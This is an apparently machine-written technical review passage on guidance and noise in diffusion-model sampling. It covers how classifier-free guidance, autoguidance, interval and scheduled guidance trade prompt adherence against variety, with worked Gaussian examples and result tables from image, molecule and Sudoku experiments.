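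On a branching two-dimensional dataset, classifier-free guidance with a weight of 4 removed stray samples but also left whole branches without samples. Autoguidance removed the stray samples while keeping the branches. On ImageNet, it reached record FIDs of 1.01 at 64 by 64 pixels and 1.25 at 512 by 512, which would be hard to reach if much variety were missing.

Later results are more mixed. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of classes, the detail within each class and the length of training in a similar toy problem. With 4 detailed classes and long training, classifier-free guidance lost the sparser parts of each class and autoguidance kept them. With 24 simple classes and an eighth of the training, autoguidance left samples between classes or in the wrong class, and classifier-free guidance corrected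 them. With 12 classes of medium detail, each method failed in the same way as before. Text-to-image models are given very specific conditions and often do poorly without guidance, which may be why classifier-free guidance is still standard for them.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, making the weak prediction by skipping some of the network's layers. This method scored higher than classifier-free guidance on aesthetics (5.71 against 5.28) but lower on HPSv2.1 (27.3 against 29.2), a learned preference score that they used as a guide to prompt adherence. They did not measure variety in this test, and the HPSv2 family is biased towards strong guidance, as described earlier.

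*Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of variety that contradict the simple account that autoguidance preserves it. On a text-to-image model with 1.9 billion parameters, 71.1% of real images had a generated image nearby under classifier-free guidance, compared with 62.8% under autoguidance. Autoguidance followed prompts better, with a VQA score of 73.5 against 70.2. The paper proposes a rival method, and its weak model was an earlier checkpoint of the same size, whereas Karras and colleagues got their best results from one that was also smaller. Even so, the result is a good reason to measure variety in a new setting rather than assume that autoguidance preserves it.

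Some work combines the two kinds of guidance, as *AudioMoG* (2025) does for audio. In its toy experiments, applying both in parallel dropped modes much as classifier-free guidance does, while a hierarchical version removed the stray samples and gave more control over the condition.

### What happens when the weight goes up

The earliest sweeps showed a narrow optimum. On 64-by-64 ImageNet, Ho and Salimans improved FID from 1.80 to 1.55 by raising the weight from 1 to 1.1, but FID worsened to 12.6 at a weight of 2 and 26.2 at a weight of 5. The Inception score rose from 54 to 260 between weights of 1 and 5. That score is higher when a classifier labels images confidently, and it doesn't measure variety within a class.

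The best weight also depends heavily on the measure. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, found the lowest FID at 1.6 and the lowest value of a similar distance, computed with a different feature network, at 2.4. The published setting is 4.5. In an informal study, raters preferred images made at 4.14 to images made at either of the two lower weights. A rater who judges single images cannot tell whether the other images for the same prompt look alike.

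*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured quality and variety separately on Stable Diffusion 1.4. As the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5, both measures of variety, recall and the Vendi score, fell. How much variety is lost also depends on the guidance method. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) compared three ways of steering an image model towards a class label, and the most accurate method also had the highest recall, 22% above one of the others. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) prove that closer alignment with the condition unavoidably reduces perceptual quality, and that each further gain in alignment reduces it more. They also find that ordinary classifier-free guidance loses more quality than this minimum, so better methods may be possible.

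For molecules, the effect on variety can be small. Forooghi, Rueda and Ngom (2026), in *Classifier-Guided Latent Diffusion for Small-Molecule Generation*, steered an unconditional model towards two properties, crossing the blood–brain barrier and inhibiting BACE-1, an enzyme targeted in drug research. They generated 1,024 molecules at each guidance strength. A molecule passed if a classifier gave it a probability above 0.5 of having the property. Scaffold diversity is the number of different core ring structures divided by the number of valid molecules.

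| Classifier strength | Barrier: passed | Barrier: scaffold diversity | BACE-1: passed | BACE-1: scaffold diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 0.876 | 8.9% | 0.867 |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 0.864 | 8.4% | 0.855 |
| 1 | 90.2% | 0.839 | 11.0% | 0.886 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 0.868 | 9.7% | 0.873 |
| 3 | 94.7% | 0.851 | 10.5% | 0.866 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.849 | 13.8% | 0.872 |

For the barrier, scaffold diversity was greatest without guidance, and Forooghi and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger guidance can narrow the range of scaffolds. The evidence is thin, because the values do not fall steadily and, with about a thousand molecules per row, each has a sampling error of roughly 0.01. For BACE-1, diversity peaked at strength 1. The model is unconditional, so strength 0 ignores the property, and strength 1 would give the ordinary conditional distribution if the classifier were perfect. For the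 barrier, the whole drop in diversity came between 0 and 1, so it may reflect restricting the output to molecules with the property. Both properties are predicted, and the BACE-1 classifier is only moderately accurate. The reported chemical validity of 100% covers only the molecules selected for the final evaluation, so it cannot show whether strong guidance produced invalid molecules more often.

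*MacroGuide* (2026) steers generation towards macrocycles, which are molecules built around a large ring. Across five guidance strengths with no other condition, validity stayed between 98.9% and 99.5% while diversity ranged from 0.752 to 0.796. With another condition, validity varied more, from 87.6% to 93.3%, and the two settings with the highest diversity had the lowest validity.

The harm from too much guidance is clearer when one request has many correct answers. *DiffSyn* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 23,961 published recipes for zeolites, porous crystals used as catalysts. Given a target crystal and an organic template molecule, the model proposes mixtures, temperatures and times. Precision is the share of generated recipes close to a published one, and recall is the share of published recipes close to a generated one. Experts set the threshold for "close" for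 each quantity, such as 5 °C for temperature and 12 hours for time. Strong guidance made the recipes too uniform and risked missing valid routes, while weak guidance made them less specific to the target. The best balance was at a weight of 2 (1.0 in the paper's convention). Both measures use only published recipes as the reference, so a good recipe unlike any published one counts as a mistake.

The less likely recipes can be the useful ones. For a zeolite called UFI, the model assigned most of the probability to temperatures between 100 and 150 °C, with a smaller mode at 175 °C. Pan and colleagues chose 175 °C, because heat speeds up crystallisation and avoids a competing product, and made the material in four experiments. If guidance had been strong enough to remove the smaller mode, the sampler would not have generated 175 °C as an option.

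### Was the lost variety worth having?

One could defend strong guidance by arguing that it mainly repairs the model's errors, so these sweeps overstate the loss of diversity. If an unguided model produces many broken images that differ from everything else, removing them lowers the diversity score without removing anything useful.

When Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged models, guidance undid nearly all of the harm. Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues generated images without a prompt, a task the unguided model did very badly. Autoguidance added useful variety, raising the share of real images with a generated image nearby from 3.6% to 34.7%. Backour and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance improved FID on a small ImageNet model only at noise levels below about 3, where the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions was smaller than the model's own error.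 At noise levels above about 5, the difference was almost entirely information about the label, and guidance made FID worse.

At the published weight for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance made the clean prediction less accurate at every step, with up to four times the squared error, so "repair" is a misleading word for what happens at each step. Backour and colleagues offer another explanation. Clean predictions are averages, so they vary less than real data, and guidance restores the missing variance. The weight that makes the two variances match is 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the usual setting is 7.5, and the same method comes close to the published weights of ten other models. This is the variance of predictions across the whole dataset, so restoring it does not guarantee varied images for any one prompt.

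Repair cannot explain all of the loss either. The Gaussian example has no model error to repair, yet a weight of 3 still halves the standard deviation. In the test by Karras and colleagues, classifier-free guidance emptied branches that were part of the true data. Recall, which counts the real images that the sampler reaches, also fell on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This suggests that valid images were lost, but it is weaker evidence than the other two because stray samples can make a sampler seem to reach more than it does.

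Strong guidance can also create errors. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines score errors that have no immediate effect on the distribution a model was trained on, and describes how guidance can make them affect samples. It cites a one-dimensional construction in which both learned scores are arbitrarily accurate on their own noisy data, but strong guidance sends most samples outside the range of the data. Training controls errors only where there are training examples, and guidance moves samples away from those regions. In the Gaussian example with a weight of 3, half of the samples lie above 2, compared with only 8% of the conditional data.

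Counting distinct valid outputs, as in the comparison of samplers A and B, shows whether guidance discards valid outputs as well as invalid ones on a given task. If it removes only invalid outputs, the count should be no lower than without guidance at any number of draws, but if it also discards valid ones, the count will be lower with enough draws. The barrier-crossing molecules allow a rough version of this test. If repeated scaffolds are equally common among molecules that pass and molecules that fail, 1,024 draws give about 800 distinct passing scaffolds at strength 0 and about 820 at strength 5. With a stricter pass mark of 0.8, the figures are about 600 and 700. By this estimate, the strongest guidance gave chemists more distinct candidates, even though scaffold diversity fell.

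## Choosing when guidance acts

A sampler determines the broad structure of its output at high noise and the detail at low noise, so guidance affects different features depending on when it acts. Varying the guidance weight during sampling can avoid some of the harm caused by a constant weight. The timing of self-conditioning and temperature changes also matters.

### When a run commits to a mode

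Take two narrow, equally common clusters centred at −m and m. At noise level σ, a noisy value x came from the cluster at m with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mx/σ²))

*Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) points out that, with an exact score, p is also the probability that the random reverse process ends in that cluster if it continues from x. Suppose someone pauses a run at x, copies it, and continues the two copies with separate fresh noise. They end in the same cluster with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging over the values of x that occur at each noise level gives:

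| Noise level at which the run is copied | Chance that both copies end in the same cluster |
|---|---|
| 4m | 53% |
| 2m | 60% |
| m | 78% |
| m/2 | 97% |

Copies with no commitment would agree half the time by chance. Most of the commitment happens while the noise level falls from 2m to m/2.

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) applies this copying test to high-dimensional data and calls the transition speciation. Its main result is that commitment becomes sudden as the dimension grows. The transition keeps about the same width on a logarithmic noise scale while the whole run gets longer, so it takes up a shrinking fraction of the run. The other common name for such an interval, critical window, comes from *Critical windows* (2024). For two round Gaussian clusters centred at −μ and μ, *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that the window lies near noise level ‖μ‖ and that its width does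 not depend on the dimension.

This explains why sampling settles broad structure first. Suppose two possible images differ by 0.1 in every one of their 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Half the distance between them is 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8, so sampling settles on one of them at a noise level around 2.8, when the noise in each number is 28 times the difference. If they differ by 0.1 only within a 4-by-4 patch, half the distance is 0.05 × √48 ≈ 0.35, so sampling settles on one much later, at a noise level around 0.35.

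The transition can also be defined by the shape of the noisy density. For the two clusters, the density has one peak above σ = m and two below it. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this split as a pitchfork. Copies made at σ = m still disagree 22% of the time. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) notes that commitment to a class and the appearance of new peaks can happen at different times, so it is safer to treat the transition as a range of noise levels than as a single moment.

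With a deterministic sampler, identical copies of a state always produce the same output, because the starting noise determines it. Guidance can still change that output if it acts before the window, when a small push can move a state across the boundary between two modes. The same push after the window only moves the state within its mode.

The copying test also works on a trained model, as long as the sampler adds fresh noise and there is a way to label the outputs. For one family of problems, *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) gives an algorithm that scans from high noise to low and stops when a test statistic indicates the window. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the copying test to diffusion over discrete values and finds the same kind of transition.

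### Three stages of guidance

In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) work out what guidance does before, during and after this commitment. They assume exact scores and the deterministic sampler. In their model, the unconditional data form one Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The data for a given prompt form several Gaussian clusters with a common variance below 1, and these clusters represent the different images that fit the prompt.

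At high noise, the conditional and unconditional clean predictions are each close to the mean of their data, and the unconditional mean is 0. The guided prediction is therefore close to w times the conditional mean. Jin and colleagues prove that, for some initial stretch of the run, guided paths are on average closer to this scaled mean than unguided paths are. Guided paths also move further from the origin, which the paper links to oversaturated colours.

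Suppose 30% of the images for a prompt lie near (1, 1) and 70% near (1, −1). The boundary between the two clusters is the horizontal axis. Unguided paths first move toward the average of the images, (1, −0.4), which is 0.4 below the axis. With a guidance weight of 3, paths first move toward (3, −1.2), which is 1.2 below the axis, so fewer of them will be above it when the clusters separate.

During mode separation, each path moves towards one cluster. For two clusters with centres equally far from the origin, Jin and colleagues prove that at every guidance weight there is a region where all paths end at the rarer cluster. They also prove that every path within a certain distance of the scaled mean ends at the more common cluster. This distance grows with the scale, and in the example it is 0.4 times the scale. The rarer cluster loses samples because early guidance has left few paths where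 they can reach it.

Jin and colleagues describe guidance as neutral at this stage, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the proof supports. The theorem shows that part of the region leading to the rarer cluster does not depend on the weight, but not that the whole region stays the same size. On the boundary used in the proof, guidance even pushes paths towards the rarer cluster.

At low noise, a path depends almost entirely on its own cluster. The conditional data are narrower than the unconditional data, so guidance strengthens the pull towards the cluster's centre. Two nearby paths in the same cluster end closer together than they would without guidance. This reduces variety within each cluster, such as differences in texture or pose, even if the samples still cover every cluster.

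Jin and colleagues tested guidance in the early stage of sampling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 50 steps and guidance weights of 3 and 9. One schedule used the high weight for the first 20% of the steps and the low weight afterwards, another did the reverse, and a third kept the high weight throughout. (The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of the first two, contradicting its main text and labelled images.) For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", the constant and early-high schedules mostly produced large windows and cool colours, while the schedule that started low gave more varied layouts and colours. For a parked bicycle, both schedules that started high showed nearly every bicycle from the side. The early-high schedule used the high weight for only a fifth of the steps, yet its images were about as uniform as those from the constant schedule. The evidence for this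 comparison is a few grids of images, without a diversity score.

The test of late guidance has numerical results, but for only one prompt. Jin and colleagues started runs from identical noise, added a small random disturbance after 20% of the steps, and measured how different the finished images were. The mean squared difference was 0.0103 with a constant weight of 3. It fell to 0.0025 with a late-high schedule, which used weights of 3, then 1, then 5, changing after 20% and 60% of the steps. Both schedules have the same average weight. But the late-high schedule also lowers the weight in the middle of the run, where stronger guidance might have helped the disturbed paths to separate, so the fourfold drop may not be due to late guidance alone.

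### Splitting the Gaussian example in two

The earlier Gaussian example gives exact figures for early and late guidance. The unconditional data have mean 0 and variance 1, the conditional data have mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the guidance weight is 3. Guidance switches on or off when the noise variance u = σ² equals 1.

While guidance is on, every path has the form derived earlier:

x = (2 + 3u)/(1 + u) + k(0.5 + u)^1.5/(1 + u)

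While it is off, the path follows dx/du = (x − 1)/(2(0.5 + u)), which gives

x = 1 + c(0.5 + u)^0.5

A run that starts with guidance on has a nearly standard normal k, and a run that starts with guidance off has a nearly standard normal c.

With guidance only above u = 1, the path reaches 2.5 + 0.919k at the switch. After that, its distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of √(0.5/1.5) = 0.577, so it ends at

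x = 1 + 0.577(1.5 + 0.919k) = 1.87 + 0.53k

With guidance only below u = 1, the path reaches 1 + 1.225c at the switch. To continue from there along a guided path, set 2.5 + 0.919k equal to 1 + 1.225c, which gives k = −1.633 + 1.333c. At u = 0, the guided path is at 2 + 0.354k, so

x = 2 + 0.354(−1.633 + 1.333c) = 1.42 + 0.47c

The last two columns below apply two possible validity rules to these distributions.

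| Guidance | Mean | Standard deviation | Above 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weight 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 76% | 68% |
| Only above noise variance 1 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 99% | 59% |
| Only below noise variance 1 | 1.42 | 0.47 | 97% | 86% |
| Throughout | 2.00 | 0.35 | 100% | 50% |

Early guidance moves the samples further than late guidance does but narrows them less. Early guidance multiplies the standard deviation by 0.75 and late guidance by 0.67, so using both halves it. If an output only has to exceed 0.5, early guidance gives higher correctness and more spread than late guidance. If the output also has to stay below 2, early guidance gives fewer correct outputs than no guidance, because it pushes too many samples past 2.

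Guidance applied only very late in sampling does little. Starting guidance at noise variance u multiplies the final standard deviation by 0.5(1 + u)/(0.5 + u). At a noise level of 0.2 (u = 0.04), the factor is 0.96, so guidance below that level narrows the samples by only 4%.

With several modes, the shift from early guidance can move paths across a boundary and remove a whole mode, which is a much greater loss of variety than a smaller standard deviation. The example with one Gaussian cannot show this loss because it has only one mode, so on its own it could suggest that early guidance is better for variety.

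### Limiting guidance to an interval

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested guidance with exact denoisers on a one-dimensional conditional distribution with two modes. A guidance weight of 6 throughout sampling almost completely removed one mode. Switching guidance off at high noise restored that mode, and switching it off at low noise as well changed little.

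They therefore proposed using a weight above 1 between two noise levels and a weight of 1 everywhere else. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, this improved the record FID from 1.81 to 1.40. The best setting was a weight of 2.0 at noise levels between 0.19 and 1.61, which covers 6 of the 32 steps. Ordinary guidance did best with a weight of only 1.2, because larger weights did too much harm at high noise levels.

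Both samplers used the same network and the same number of steps. The interval version used less computation, since unguided steps need only one prediction, but it had three settings to tune instead of one. Its advantage came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones). A smaller model improved from 2.23 to 1.68. Its best interval stayed the same with half or twice as many steps.

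The upper limit of the interval matters more than the lower one. Images lose variety if it is too high, and guidance acts too briefly to help if it is too low. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest tuning the upper limit first, with the lower limit at zero, and then raising the lower limit to save computation. The best interval depends on the measure used. When they replaced the feature network behind FID with DINOv2, the best interval shifted upward, to 0.60–5.00, with a guidance weight of 2.9.

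They also tried switching guidance on or off at a single step to see which steps mattered. This consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over many consecutive steps. Testing whole intervals is therefore a better way to tune a schedule.

### Schedules that peak in the middle

Later schedules change the guidance weight gradually. Jin and colleagues increase it linearly until halfway through the steps, then lower it. In β-CFG, another 2025 method, the weight follows the bell-like curve of a beta distribution. The 2024 experiments found no gain from smooth weights over a plain interval, so the evidence for smooth weights comes from newer comparisons.

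Jiang and Ma derive a schedule from their formula for what guidance samples. When the weight varies, the formula multiplies w − 1 at each moment by the rate at which the forward process adds noise. In a standard noise schedule, that rate is about 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end, so a constant weight acts mostly at high noise. Let b be this rate and a the factor by which the forward process has shrunk the signal, so that the noise has variance 1 − a². Their weight is

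w = 1 + C(w̄ − 1) a(1 − a²)/b

where w̄ is the average weight and C keeps that average fixed. Dividing by b removes the imbalance. The factor a reduces guidance when hardly any signal is present, and 1 − a² reduces it near the end, where small errors in the network cause large errors in the score. With the standard linear noise schedule, the weight peaks at a noise level of about 0.8.

In a toy problem with exact scores, ten points lie evenly around a circle, and the condition makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the rest. A perfect conditional sampler would return these four equally often. With a constant weight of 9, the least frequent of the four appeared 0.10 times as often as the most frequent, while a time-varying weight with the same average gave a ratio of 0.81. The time-varying weight omitted the factor 1 − a², because exact scores have no errors to amplify. Constant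 guidance nearly eliminated the outer two of the four points, which lie further from the direction of the four points' average. Early guidance can therefore remove a mode because it lies off to one side, even if it is as likely as the others.

Both papers also compared schedules on text-to-image models. The table gives their results at an average guidance weight of 7. Jin and colleagues used ten steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and measured diversity by the distance between image features. Jiang and Ma used eight steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured diversity with the Vendi score. Preference in the table is the ImageReward score, which tends to be higher for strongly guided images.

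| Schedule | SD 3.5: preference | SD 3.5: FID | SD 3.5: diversity | SD 1.5: preference | SD 1.5: FID | SD 1.5: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.553 | 32.9 | 1.105 | −0.104 | 67.7 | 5.40 |
| Interval | 0.727 | 27.9 | 1.122 | −0.255 | 70.8 | 5.95 |
| Beta-shaped | 0.831 | 29.8 | 1.217 | −0.103 | 68.1 | 5.44 |
| Straight up and down | 0.950 | 28.5 | 1.196 | – | – | – |
| Jiang and Ma's formula | – | – | – | −0.115 | 67.9 | 5.71 |

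Interval guidance had the best FID but only a small gain in diversity on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it had the greatest diversity and the worst FID. The measures and models differ, so neither result rules out the other. (Jiang and Ma calculated FID from only 1,000 images, which makes the values high.)

Both comparisons fixed the number of steps and the average weight, which forces interval guidance to be very strong while it is on. In Jiang and Ma's tests, the interval covers 60% of the time range, so an average weight of 7 requires a weight of 11 inside it, and an average of 23 requires almost 38. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues instead tuned the weight for each method and got their best FID with a weight of only 2.

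Jiang and Ma argue that some of the diversity of interval guidance is distortion. At an average guidance weight of 23, interval guidance with eight steps had a Vendi score of 6.80 but a very poor FID of 110.9. With 32 steps, its FID improved to 75.4 and its Vendi score fell to 5.19, which supports their argument. It was still more varied than their own schedule, which had a Vendi score of 4.72 and a better FID of 70.0. Distortion probably accounts for much, but not all, of interval guidance's lead in diversity at eight steps.

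A schedule also helps more when sampling takes fewer steps. At an average weight of 9, the up-and-down schedule of Jin and colleagues raised diversity from 0.867 to 1.191 with five steps, but only from 1.201 to 1.231 with 20. A constant high weight does particularly badly when the steps are coarse, so results from very short runs exaggerate the benefit for anyone who can use longer ones.

Jin and colleagues tested the three-stage theory more directly by moving the peak, using ten steps and an average weight of 7.

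| Peak, as a share of the steps | Preference | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.752 | 31.7 | 1.221 |
| 40% | 0.940 | 28.8 | 1.231 |
| 60% | 0.935 | 27.7 | 1.196 |
| 80% | 0.896 | 27.1 | 1.162 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that guidance works best when it peaks in the middle, and the preference scores support this. However, if early guidance were the main cause of lost variety, the peak at 20% should have had the lowest diversity score, but the peak at 80% did. Distorted images may have raised the early peak's diversity score, since its preference score and FID were the worst of the four. The feature distance may also respond more to fine detail, which late guidance makes more uniform, than to composition.

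### Learning the schedule

A schedule can also come from optimisation. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) learn a separate guidance weight for each step without changing the diffusion model. They choose a target distribution proportional to p(x)p(c | x)^λ, where a larger λ favours samples that match the condition more closely, and adjust the weights to minimise the divergence of the sampler's output from this target. In each round, they generate samples, estimate how changing each weight would affect the divergence, make a limited change, and run the sampler again to check it.

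On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps and compared each at the setting with its lowest FID. On the DiT-XL/2 model, the learned schedule had an FID of 5.29 and a recall of 0.691, interval guidance had 5.33 and 0.715, and constant guidance had 5.79 and 0.704. On EDM2-S, the learned schedule and interval guidance were almost level, with FIDs of 4.83 and 4.81 and recalls of 0.743 and 0.747. The learned schedule had higher precision on both models.

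So interval guidance still covered more of the real images, and on DiT-XL/2 even a constant weight did. The learning objective may be part of the reason. One of its terms is the divergence of the generated distribution from the data, which mainly penalises samples where data are rare, although Chen and colleagues call it a coverage term. As in the perplexity example, dropping half of the modes adds only log 2 to this divergence. The objective can therefore improve despite such a loss if the samples agree more closely with the condition.

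*Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) makes the guidance weight depend on the sample as well as the step. A small network sets the weight from the noisy state, the noise level and the condition, and is trained against a second network that evaluates the results. In principle, the weight can then adapt to different prompts, which may have their critical windows at different noise levels.

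### Is a later start always safer?

The image results could suggest that guidance should start as late as possible to protect variety. *MacroGuide* tests a late start on molecules. At each step, its guidance adds a penalty that pulls the atoms into one connected molecule with a macrocycle of the required size. A macrocycle here is a ring of at least 12 non-hydrogen atoms. The molecules must also fit into a protein pocket.

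The experiment delayed the penalty by different amounts in a run of 1,000 steps. A molecule is valid if standard chemistry software can read it, and successful if it is also in one piece. Every molecule here was in one piece, so validity and success are equal. The physical checks come from the PoseBusters test suite and include bond angles and collisions between atoms. Diversity and the pass rate on these checks are measured only for successful macrocycles. The last column shows the share of all draws that meet every requirement, which is success times the macrocycle share times the pass rate.

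| Guided steps at the end of the run | Valid | Successful | Macrocycles among successful | Diversity | Pass all physical checks | Meet every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 85.8% | 0.3% | 0.626 | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (all) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 0.712 | 57.5% | 53% |
| 900 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 0.711 | 59.8% | 55% |
| 800 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 98.9% | 0.698 | 55.2% | 50% |
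| 700 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 0.695 | 54.7% | 49% |
| 600 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 0.672 | 50.3% | 46% |
| 500 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 99.5% | 0.686 | 55.1% | 52% |
| 400 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 0.676 | 48.6% | 44% |
| 300 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 99.5% | 0.670 | 37.6% | 34% |
| 200 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 96.5% | 0.672 | 31.9% | 26% |
| 100 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 93.5% | 0.704 | 17.8% | 14% |

Each row with a delayed start is based on 200 molecules, so validity has a standard error of about 2 percentage points and small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The fall from 53% to 14% in the last column is far too large to be sampling error. Most of that fall would not show in validity alone, because even with only 100 guided steps, 84% of the molecules were valid and nearly all of those contained the ring.

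*MacroGuide* explains that a molecule's overall shape forms early. If the penalty also acts early, later steps can adjust the chemistry around the ring. If it starts near the end, it has to bend an almost finished molecule into a ring, with few steps left for repairs. The individual checks fit this account. With guidance throughout, 88.8% of the macrocycles had acceptable bond angles and 90.7% kept an acceptable distance from the protein. With guidance in only the last 100 steps, both shares fell to 56.1%.

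*MacroGuide* also reports that guidance can start halfway with minimal impact. The table supports this for validity, the ring and the physical checks as a whole. But the share of molecules at an acceptable distance from the protein had already fallen to 78.6% when guidance started halfway, so a molecule's final shape may look reasonable and still fit the pocket badly.

A later start also means fewer guided steps, so the poor results could come from too little guidance rather than from its timing. A second experiment helps separate these explanations by applying the penalty at regular intervals throughout the run. Guiding every fifth step uses the same 200 guided steps as starting with 200 left. It produced molecules that met every requirement in 40% of draws, compared with 26% for the late start, and their diversity was 0.723 instead of 0.672. Guiding every second step and starting halfway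 both use 500 guided steps, and both met every requirement in about 52% of draws. Timing therefore matters even when the number of guided steps is the same, but only once the start is late enough.

Starting guidance late also did not preserve diversity, which fell from 0.712 with guidance throughout to about 0.67 when guidance started with 600 to 200 steps left. It rose back to 0.704 when guidance started with 100 steps left, but most of those macrocycles failed the physical checks, and distortion may have raised the score. The cause of the fall is unclear. Perhaps late guidance forms rings from the model's usual shapes, while early guidance leads to shapes the model would rarely produce without it.

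The image experiments do not contradict this, because an image model still receives the prompt outside the guidance interval, where the weight is 1, and can form a composition that fits it. The molecule model has no information about the ring requirement before the ring penalty starts, and without the penalty only 0.3% of its successful molecules would contain the ring. Guidance can therefore reasonably start late if it only strengthens a condition the model already receives, but if it is the only source of the requirement, it has to start before sampling fixes the relevant structure.

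Even for images, delaying guidance reduces correctness. Jiang and Ma removed the factor 1 − a² from their schedule, which shifted guidance towards low noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at an average weight of 7, this raised the Vendi score from 5.71 to 6.53, but worsened FID from 67.9 to 75.9 and lowered the preference score from −0.115 to −0.377.

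## Adding and removing noise during sampling

Guidance changes the clean prediction that a sampler moves towards. A sampler can also keep the same prediction and change the amount of random noise in each run. Papers describe several such changes as adding noise or lowering the temperature, but these changes affect correctness and diversity in different ways.

### Matched noise, shrunken noise and restarts

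The stochastic samplers described earlier add fresh noise and strengthen the pull towards the clean prediction to match it:

x′ = x + h(1/σ + β)(D − x) + σ√(2βh) z

Here h is the decrease in the noise level, z is Gaussian noise, and β sets how much noise the sampler adds. In theory, this matched noise does not change the distribution of samples.

Protein models usually keep the stronger pull but add less noise than it calls for. In the notation used here, Cheng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Length Generative Protein Design via Generalized Poisson Flow*, use the update

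x′ = x + h(1/σ + β)(D − x) + σ√(2βγh) z

with a noise scale γ below 1. The samples then no longer follow the data distribution. Suppose the data form one Gaussian with standard deviation s, and β = 1/σ. The variance V of the noisy states satisfies

dV/dσ = 4σV/(s² + σ²) − 2γσ

For runs that start at high noise, the solution is very nearly V = γ(s² + σ²), so the finished samples have variance γs². With γ = 0.35, their standard deviation is 59% of the data's. Lowering the temperature to γ means raising the density to the power 1/γ, which narrows a Gaussian by the same amount, so researchers call this low-temperature sampling.

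Shrinking the added noise has a different effect from lowering the temperature when the data has several modes. Lowering the temperature of the three equal clusters at 1, 2 and 3 would narrow each cluster and leave a third of the samples in each. Shrinking the noise favours the middle cluster, because the pull that the added noise no longer balances draws states towards the mean of the data while the noise level is still high. With γ = 0, a run that starts 80 away from the mean at noise level 80 is only 0.02 away at noise level 1, so practically every run ends at the centre of the cluster at 2. The deterministic sampler adds no noise either, but it also drops the extra pull, so it still returns a third of its samples from each cluster.

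A sampler can also discard the current state once the denoiser has used it, and add fresh noise to the clean prediction. Drozdova and colleagues call this Tweedie reprojection. It amounts to restarting from the clean prediction at every step, and it belongs to a wider set of updates that includes two familiar samplers:

| Sampler | Next state |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | D + (σ′/σ)(x − D) |
| DDPM | D + (σ′/σ)²(x − D) + σ′√(1 − σ′²/σ²) z |
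| Restart | D + σ′z |

If the gap x − D has standard deviation σ, the update in every row leaves a gap with standard deviation σ′, but the updates differ in how much of the old noise they keep. The deterministic sampler keeps all of it, DDPM replaces a little at each step, and a restart replaces all of it, so a run can switch modes late. At noise level 0.5, a restart from the centre of the cluster at 2 lands closer to one of the other clusters 32% of the time.

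Restarts lose variation within each mode because the clean prediction is an average. For the single Gaussian with variance s², a restart at noise level σ changes the variance of the clean predictions from W to r²(W + σ²), where r = s²/(s² + σ²). After many steps, W settles at s⁴/(2s² + σ²), which approaches s²/2 as σ approaches zero. Even with a perfect denoiser and unlimited steps, the samples keep only 71% of the data's standard deviation. This loss doesn't affect the Sudoku outputs, because the last stage rounds every cell to a digit.

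### One Sudoku network, five samplers

Drozdova and colleagues trained three copies of a small transformer, with about 0.8 million parameters, on completed Sudoku grids and tested each copy on 2,000 puzzles. Each cell is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 in the position of its digit and 0 elsewhere. The sampler resets the given clues after every step and ends by choosing the digit with the largest number in each cell.

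The 21-clue puzzles have clues in random positions, and any valid grid that keeps the clues counts as correct. Sudoku-Extreme contains harder puzzles with exactly one solution each. The queens task is to produce a full 14-queens board with no queens given. In the graph task, the network receives the links of an 18-node graph and must determine which nodes a path connects, after training on graphs with only 12 nodes.

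| Sampler | Sudoku, 21 clues | Sudoku-Extreme, one try | 14 queens | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 20% | 4% | 4% | 58% |
| DDPM | 31% | 5% | 6% | 67% |
| Constant matched noise | 21% | 4% | 4% | 56% |
| Decaying matched noise | 81% | 18% | 15% | 89% |
| Restart | 95% | 26% | 25% | 95% |

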